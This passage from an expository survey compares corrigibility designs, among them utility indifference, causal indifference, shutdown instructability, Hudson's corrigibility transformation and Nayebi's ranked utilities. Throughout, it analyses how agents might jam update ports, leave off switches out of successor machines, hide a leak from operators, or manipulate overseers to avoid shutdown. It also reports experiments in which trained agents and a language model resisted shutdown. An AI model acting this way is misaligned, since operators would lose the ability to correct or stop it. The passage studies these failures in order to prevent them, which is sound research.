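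The designer also has to define a good shutdown, which may be hard. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that has begun to construct a building. Stopping all its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent may have to run for days.

### What an indifferent robot neglects

Soares and colleagues prove that, until the robot observes a press, it acts exactly as if it cared only about *U*ₙ and believed that nobody would press the button. A robot with that belief has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the value of normal work from 10 to 9.99, the robot leaves it broken.

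The protection against sabotage is equally weak. If disabling the button left the robot 0.01 better off instead of 0.01 worse off, the robot would disable it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a similar problem with a simple version of the method, which compensates the robot only for what it could still expect on reaching the button. The robot accepts shutdown if going around the button would leave it even slightly worse off, but otherwise it may go around. Carey calls this brittle and suggests basing the compensation on what the robot would expect if it avoided shutdown.

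Successors are a more serious problem. Suppose the robot is writing software for a second machine, and including an off switch would reduce the value of its work by 0.01. If it leaves the switch out, the second machine will keep running after a press, an outcome that has a value of −1,000 under *U*ₛ. That penalty should strongly deter the robot from leaving the switch out, but the correction cancels it.

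| | Normal work | Shutdown | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the switch | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| Without the switch | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The robot leaves the switch out, and would do so no matter how bad the result of pressing it. Soares and colleagues think this flaw is hard to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They say Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes an agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

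This version of utility indifference also distorts how the robot bets. The robot would sign a contract that adds 0.01 to the value of its work if the shutdown button is not pressed and subtracts 1,000 if it is, even when a press is almost certain. For the same reason, it would start a reaction that needs constant cooling without planning for what happens if the operator switches the robot off halfway through.

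The distortion gets stranger if the agent can link the button to other events. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected value is 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected value, which is calculated assuming no press, rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button.

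Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that an agent will act as if an event were impossible if its reward is the same constant whenever the event happens and it cannot change the event's probability. A press of the shutdown button doesn't meet the second requirement if the agent can build an arm that affects whether the button is pressed.

### Deciding as if someone else had set the button

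Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse an improved method that Jessica Taylor described in 2016, called causal indifference. The robot imagines two cases. In one, something outside its control has made the operator ask for a shutdown, and in the other, it has made the operator not ask. The robot then chooses the plan with the highest value of

E[*U*ₙ | do(no request)] + E[*U*ₛ | do(request)]

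"Do" marks an intervention, which sets the request directly, regardless of what would normally have caused it. The robot therefore can't raise its score by influencing the request, but it scores higher if it is ready for both cases.

The earlier examples show the difference. Suppose *U*ₛ is 1 if everything shuts down on request, 0 if the robot stays on because its button is broken, and −1,000 if a second machine keeps running.

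| Choice | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the button | 9.99 | 9.99 + 1 = 10.99 |
| Leave it broken | 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Give the second machine a switch | 9.99 | 9.99 + 1 = 10.99 |
| Leave the switch out | 10 | 10 − 1,000 = −990 |
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

The robot now repairs the button and gives the second machine a switch. It also gains nothing from the arm, because the imagined intervention determines whether there is a request before the coin can affect the outcome.

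Whether the robot has a reason to repair a broken button depends on where the designer places the intervention. If the intervention sets the operator's request, a broken button stops the request from reaching the robot, so the robot has a reason to fix it. If the intervention sets the signal inside the robot, the signal arrives even when the button is broken, so the robot no longer has that reason.

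The robot's bets may still be distorted, but in the opposite direction. The formula gives both cases equal weight, even if the operator asks for a shutdown only once in a million days. The robot would give up almost 1 unit of normal work every day to gain 1 unit in a case that hardly ever occurs. The designer could choose other weights, but a very low weight on shutdown would give the robot little reason to prepare for it.

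### Shutdown instructability

Even if a robot would obey a shutdown order, its operator may not know when to give one. Carey and Everitt therefore define a broader standard, shutdown instructability, which has three conditions.

- Obedience: if the operator asks for a shutdown, the robot shuts down, along with any subagents it has built.
- Vigilance: the robot ensures that the operator asks for a shutdown whenever, given what the operator knows, letting it continue would be worse.
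- Caution: shutting the robot down would not, on average, leave the operator below a neutral level of utility, set at 0.

Caution prevents a robot from escaping shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the robot has started a reaction that will lead to a utility of −50 if the robot shuts down and −20 if it carries on. A vigilant operator lets it carry on, so the robot escapes shutdown without disobeying anyone. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions gives the person an average utility of at least 0. Such an agent may still manipulate people. For instance, it could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant person would let it continue.

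Carey and Everitt contrast this standard with shutdown alignment, in which the agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not it follows instructions. A chatbot could manipulate a user into giving the opposite of the instruction they would otherwise have given, then disobey it. It would shut down at the right times, but a user who wanted it to obey would be worse off than with no chatbot. They prove that obedience and vigilance together protect people against such changes in what they want, provided people stay vigilant after the change. The assistance robot aims at shutdown alignment, so it doesn't offer this protection.

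Neither kind of indifference guarantees vigilance. Suppose the store robot can save 0.01 by sending the operator cheerful reports that leave out a leak. It sends them for that saving, even though it has no interest in preventing a shutdown. The operator doesn't hear about the leak and never asks for a shutdown, which the robot would have accepted. Carey and Everitt construct a similar case in which both methods lead the agent to manipulate a person, who may then fail to request a shutdown they want.

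Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximizes reward subject to the three conditions. It meets the standard whenever any policy can, but it requires information about what would be worse for the operator. Applying the algorithm directly requires the operator's true utility function, and they acknowledge that a designer who had that function could simply build an agent to maximize it.

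### Switching to a new goal

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply indifference to goal modification. Their agent pursues a reward function *R* until a certain time and a new one, *R*′, from then on. Just after the change, it receives a one-off correction:

expected future reward under *R*, if it had kept pursuing *R* − expected future reward under *R*′

If the store robot expects 10 from filling orders and 3 from avoiding spills, each measured on its own scale, the correction is 7. With the correction, the robot expects 3 + 7 = 10 if the change happens, the same as if it doesn't, so it gains nothing by blocking the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for *R* before the change and for *R*′ afterwards.

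The second part of the correction keeps the agent from working towards the new goal too early. In one example, a robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks one attendee in a hundred and penalizes mistakes. If the robot maximizes its total reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks, for an expected reward of 0.99 per attendee instead of about 0.50. With the correction, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, then switches to selling drinks to anyone wearing one.

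Correcting for a goal change takes more information than correcting for a shutdown. A designer can define *U*ₛ in advance, and an orderly shutdown is worth about the same every time. A new goal may be one that nobody had thought of when the robot was built, and somebody has to estimate how well the robot will do at it. The correction also requires an estimate of how well the robot would have done at the old goal, which nobody can check after the change.

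Both estimates have to match the robot's own. Suppose the robot expects 3 from avoiding spills, but the designer expects 5 and sets the correction at 5. The robot then values the change at 8 and would give up almost 2 to prevent it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise doing the calculation in the agent's model of the world, even where that model is wrong. The designer does not have to understand the old goal as long as the robot can estimate its value. This is useful if the designer is changing the goal because it turned out to be a mistake.

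The correction is also unstable, because an agent could delete it without gaining or losing any expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal. If the designer subtracts 99% of it, the store robot's correction is 7.03 and the change is worth 10.03. But a robot that could influence the operator's decision would then have a small incentive to cause the change.

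Until the change, the robot pursues only its old goal. It would throw away the store's spill kits to save 0.01, and it has no reason to ensure that a second machine will also accept new goals. Hudson's design, by contrast, makes an agent indifferent to updates by letting it act as if it could refuse them without penalty.

### No preference about how long to run

Thornley's theorems help explain why ordinary indifference is hard to sustain. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a slight improvement to either makes it prefer that one, so any change in its prospects can give it a reason to interfere with the button. It may give up a lot to do so. In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it cares only about the number of facts, it will give up all 50 to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. Armstrong's correction avoids these results by violating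 one of the theorems' conditions, that an agent's preference between two outcomes must not depend on its other options. For the store robot, being off is worth 10 on an ordinary day and 15 on a day when it could have earned 15. Thornley sees some promise in this but, given the failures that Soares and colleagues found, explores dropping a different condition, completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences between lifetimes of the same length but none between lifetimes of different lengths, even after a small improvement to one of them. Under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it could not change its chance of being shut down at any given time.

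Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train this. Their agents collected coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The reward shrank each time an agent repeated a lifetime length, and the agent could not remember its earlier choices, so its best policy was to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible. In new grids, these agents varied their lifetimes and collected about 74% of the value available in the lifetime they chose. Agents with an ordinary reward always chose the same length in a given grid and collected 64% to 67%. Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model on similar choices, then gave it 100 scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. It did so in 47% of them, compared with 91% for a model trained on the ordinary reward, but 47% is about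 the rate expected from choosing at random. A model that had fully learned the intended preferences would never have influenced the overseer, because the other option yielded more for any given length of life.

Thorstad objects that such agents sacrifice too much performance. If an agent can live for two steps or five, it chooses the short life half the time, however many coins it could collect in the longer one. Thorstad compares this to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail for it, they will be richer if they don't pay. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores the gains from a longer life. They expect the agents to be useful in the ordinary sense when outcomes are uncertain, but have not yet tested this. Even if the agents are useful in this sense, one that treats its chances of shutdown as fixed would neglect a broken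 button, as the indifferent robot does, if repairing it meant achieving slightly less however long it lived.

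## Goals built to accept updates

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns nearly any goal into one that gives the agent a reason to accept updates, including shutdown. Unlike methods that make an agent indifferent to a new goal, it doesn't require an estimate of how well the agent will do at that goal. Hudson circulated the idea in 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* had already described a safety layer that lets authorized people change an agent's goals, but its proofs cover only "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break the layer.

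### Refusing at no cost

Suppose the operator can send the store robot a new goal through an update port. The robot thinks there is a 40% chance of an update. It expects its work to be worth 10 by its current goal if no update arrives and 3 if one does. It can also jam the port first, which takes time and reduces the value of its work to 9.5. A robot that can't refuse updates expects only 7.2 if it leaves the port alone, so it jams the port to get 9.5.

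The transformation has four steps.

1. The designer lets the robot refuse any update at no cost. Every action now has two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them.

2. The robot predicts how much each action would be worth by its current goal if it refused updates. Working is worth 10, and jamming the port first is worth 9.5.

3. That prediction becomes the reward for both versions of the action. The accepting version also earns a small fixed bonus, here 1.

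4. The robot chooses the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores all later rewards.

| Choice | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept updates | 7.2 | 11 |
| Jam the port, refuse updates | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Jam the port, accept updates | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The robot therefore works and accepts updates. Any positive bonus has this effect, because the bonus is the same for every action. The robot earns it for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. Accepting earns 11 and refusing earns 10, even if the robot knows that the new goal will lead to fewer orders and is certain that the operator is making a mistake.

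### Why the robot must ignore later rewards

If the robot added up its rewards over many rounds, it would again have a reason to refuse. Suppose 100 rounds remain, each worth 11 to the robot, and that after an update it would choose actions worth only 4 by its current reward function. Refusing once loses the bonus of 1 but avoids a 40% chance of losing 7 in each of the other 99 rounds, an expected loss of about 277.

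Ignoring later rewards is not enough by itself. If the robot's predictions allowed for updates instead of assuming refusal, it would jam the port, because jamming would earn an immediate reward of 9.5 and working would earn 7.2. The predictions extend over the whole future, so the robot can still carry out long plans.

Hudson also has the robot receive each reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. By the time the robot could tamper with its goal or its predictions, it has already received the reward for that action. This timing also gives the robot no reason to prevent the operator from interrupting an action halfway through.

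Hudson proves that, until the first update request, the transformed agent performs as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues that goal directly. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to which goal is installed, and that the environment responds to both agents in the same way. Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts updates, which would help that agent.

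Unlike the indifferent robot, Hudson's robot has no reason to build an arm that presses the button whenever a coin lands tails. It calculates as if it would refuse a press, not as if no press will come, so the arm doesn't change the value it expects. But because it calculates as if it would stay on, it would still start a reaction that needs constant cooling and make no plans for its own shutdown. Hudson doesn't discuss either case, but both conclusions follow from the definition.

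### What the transformation leaves out

Like the indifferent robot, the transformed robot has no reason to repair a broken update port. It avoids jamming the port only because jamming loses value, so it would jam the port if doing so saved time. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block updates as a side effect, and advises designers to ensure that any disruption of the update channel loses the agent at least a little value.

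The robot accepts updates only through channels its designer chose. It still has the usual reason to stop someone from cutting its power or editing its memory directly. The designer thus decides in advance which corrections are legitimate. A delegative learner can't work this out from its estimate of the goal. But a competitor who steals the operator's password can install any goal. Hudson recommends deciding carefully who may use the channels and which changes they may make.

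This kind of goal must be extended to cover machines that the robot creates. Suppose the robot is writing software for a second machine, and the result is worth 10 without an update port. Adding a port reduces this by 0.01, and the chance that the operator will use it reduces the expected value to 8. Hudson lets the robot refuse updates to every machine it creates, and to any machines those create, and the robot predicts outcomes on the assumption that it will refuse them all. Adding the port then reduces the value by only 0.01. The designer also penalizes any action that creates a machine without this kind of goal, by more than the largest possible difference in value between actions. With a penalty of 20, leaving out the port is worth −10 and including it is worth 9.99.

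The designer has to know which actions to penalize, but Hudson does not try to fully define creating an agent. For now, Hudson suggests counting any action that trains a neural network on a goal that resists updates. The robot could still write a conventional program that ignores its off switch, and this rule would not count it.

### Two grid worlds

Hudson compared the transformation with four other ways of training agents in small grid worlds. One group of agents received only the original reward. Two groups also received a reward for accepting an update, small for one and large for the other. A fourth group could not refuse updates.

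The first experiment tested shutdown. To reach a goal worth 32, the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down unless it had pushed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was a designated channel. The agent was meant to disable the other tile and accept shutdown from the designated one.

Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. When both tiles were active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the 90% maximum, and no other group did so in more than 9.4%. Agents that couldn't refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs, which is consistent with having learned to avoid shutdown. When the designated tile was inactive from the start, the transformed agents always reached the goal.

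The result for large rewards is harder to interpret. These agents refused shutdown in 75% of runs, even though accepting it would have earned them 128, four times the reward for reaching the goal. They had not learned the best behaviour by the end of training, so their refusals are weak evidence of what fully trained agents would do. In theory, fully trained agents should keep stepping back onto the tile until it shuts them down.

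The second experiment tested a change of goal. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it had a 90% chance of receiving an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The intended behaviour was to ignore the supervision and accept the update.

| Agent | Runs with an accepted update, fruit on 60% of tiles | Runs with an accepted update, fruit on 20% of tiles |
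|---|---|---|
| Original reward only | 5% | 5% |
| Unable to refuse | 30% | 65% |
| Large reward for accepting | 96% | 74% |
| Transformed goal | 98% | 95% |

The agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. The large reward worked nearly as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but not where it was scarce. The paper gives two conflicting explanations for this. According to the main text, agents given the large reward passed up ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit, but according to the appendix, they never learned to seek it out. The counts support the appendix, since these agents picked fewer supervised fruits than the transformed ones where fruit was scarce.

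Hudson also described the transformed goal to language models in a prompt. They disabled a monitor much less often, but the prompt explicitly told them not to.

### Would a trained agent have this goal?

A reader of an early version compared the proposal with "safely interruptible agents", a 2016 design by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. Their agent follows the best policy for its original goal unless someone signals it to stop. Hudson points out that their design requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. The transformation works even if the agent knows about itself and the signals.

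The reader noted that Hudson's agent first has to learn what its actions are worth when it refuses updates. This seemed safe only in a simulation, because the agent doesn't accept correction while it is learning. Hudson replied that training could start from a model that already understands the world well, and that the remaining danger applies to training any advanced AI. That is true, but it means the transformation doesn't protect people during this stage.

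The reader also doubted that trained agents pursue their reward at all. Hudson agreed that they may not, but argued that an agent without a consistent goal has less reason to resist updates, and that training would reward accepting them with every action, whatever the agent was pursuing. This reply is reasonable for an agent with no long-term goal. But an agent might learn to care about filling orders in the long run and accept updates only in situations like those in training. Hudson considers it at least as reasonable to expect agents to be short-sighted by default and to develop long-term goals only if something in training encourages them, but the grid worlds are too simple to test this.

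The early version assumed that agents judge actions by what they cause. The reader objected that an AI might reason differently, for instance by treating its choice as evidence about other things. Hudson expected training to favour causal reasoning and suggested training for it explicitly if necessary, but doubted that this would be robust.

### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent several utilities instead of transforming one. Its author, Aran Nayebi, ranks five of them, from most to least important:

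1. Deference: the agent gets +1 if it waits for the human's decision, and −1 if it acts without one or switches itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses utility if it changes the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness: it gets +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses utility if it changes how well various other goals could be achieved, compared with doing nothing.
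5. The task, such as filling orders.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety terms. Suppose the weights are 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. If the agent waits instead of acting, it gains 22 from deference and loses at most 19 in total (12 from truthfulness, 5 from low impact and 2 from the task). It therefore waits even if it is certain that its plan is good and that the operator will stop it.

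Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round of an off-switch game where the human and the agent may have different information. Every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task. This holds even where the assistant studied by Garber and colleagues would bypass the human. A second theorem allows for errors in planning and in the learned utilities. With the weights above and a penalty of at least 0.5 for any irreversible action, the chance of failure is at most about 2.5% when the combined error is 0.01.

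These guarantees apply to a robot that waits for approval every time, no matter how well it knows the store. Such a robot would be as tiresome as the household robot that asks before rinsing each plate.

The theorem for many rounds has a much stricter condition, that the robot must lose more by misbehaving in one round than it could gain in all later rounds. Under the definitions in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, this is possible only if the discount *γ* is below 1/11, whatever the weights, so a reward in the next round counts for less than a tenth as much as one now. Widening the gaps between the weights as *γ* approaches 1, as Nayebi suggested, therefore can't satisfy the condition. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds, multiplying the error by more than 2.5 billion over ten rounds. The theorem's guarantee of a net benefit to people is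 even weaker, because it requires zero error and the highest possible task value in every round.

These theorems concern shutdown, and no theorem establishes that the agent accepts new goals. The 2026 version does add a term to the low-impact utility that penalizes the agent for affecting whether its own values change, compared with doing nothing. Nayebi intends the term to stop the agent from changing its values or persuading someone else to change them. It should also discourage the agent from blocking a change the operator was about to make, because that change would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

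In the model, creating an agent means copying the five utilities into it, so successors inherit them. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that writes a second machine's software without copying the utilities, or a robot whose own utilities an attacker has overwritten. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate the standard, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

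### Giving a delegative learner such a goal

None of these papers combines its goals with Kosoy's delegative learner, so the following comparison is an inference from their definitions.

Hudson's transformation could remove the conflict over the switch cabinet. If a delegative robot is sure the store will close without it, it treats a press of the switch as a trap and expects a sane operator to lock the cabinet. Suppose the designer lets the robot refuse shutdown without penalty, and the robot plans and checks its actions as if it would refuse. In its model, a press then does no harm, so a sane operator could leave the cabinet open, and locking it would only waste time. When someone does press the switch, the bonus leads the robot to accept shutdown.

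The designer would have to exempt accepting updates from the robot's safety check. Otherwise, because Kosoy's rule counts a change of utility function as a trap, the robot would delegate the decision or, once confident, refuse the update.

Kosoy's guarantee would be harder to keep, because a robot that accepts an early update can have a large regret as measured by its old goal. Hudson avoids this by comparing performance only until the first update request, but a bound on long-run regret doesn't guarantee much over a short period. A regret of 0.1 over a horizon of 10,000 rounds is equivalent to about 1,000 rounds of lost reward. If the first update request arrives after 500 rounds, the robot may have earned nothing by then and still be within the bound.

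The designer also couldn't use Hudson's reward directly in Kosoy's algorithm, because Kosoy's theorem requires one known reward function for all hypotheses and Hudson's reward is a prediction that differs between them. Instead, the delegative learner would have to make the predictions, and the transformed goal would determine whether it accepts updates. This could help Hudson's agent, which normally learns its predictions by trial and error and so can't safely learn about traps. An advisor could show it which valve is safe. But Hudson's training method also has the agent refuse some updates to learn what happens when it does, and in a store with traps, refusing even one shutdown could be fatal.

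Nayebi's ranking fits less well. Kosoy's bound becomes useful only as *γ* approaches 1, while Nayebi's theorem for many rounds needs *γ* below 1/11, so the two guarantees can't usefully apply to the same agent. A designer could borrow Hudson's approach and have the robot maximize the ranked utilities one round at a time, with predicted long-run reward as the task. Nayebi's theorem for a single round might then apply in each round, but the robot would have to ask for approval every round. Over 10,000 rounds, Kosoy's learner makes only about 10 requests, ignoring constants.

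The designs also require different things of the operator. Kosoy's advisor has to be available whenever the robot asks and must never choose a trap. Someone who sends updates through Hudson's channel can act at any time and needs no special knowledge for the robot to accept them. But a robot with only this channel could flood the building on its first morning, because the operator can't warn it about a danger they haven't noticed.

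If the same operator both gives advice and sends updates, a change of goal can make the robot's earlier lessons unreliable. The robot has learned which actions the operator would take to fill orders safely. Some of those actions may cause spills that were harmless under the old goal but are traps under the new one, and the robot's check would still allow those actions. To prevent this, the designer would need hypotheses about how the operator behaves under each possible goal, so that an update makes the robot uncertain again and it resumes asking for advice.
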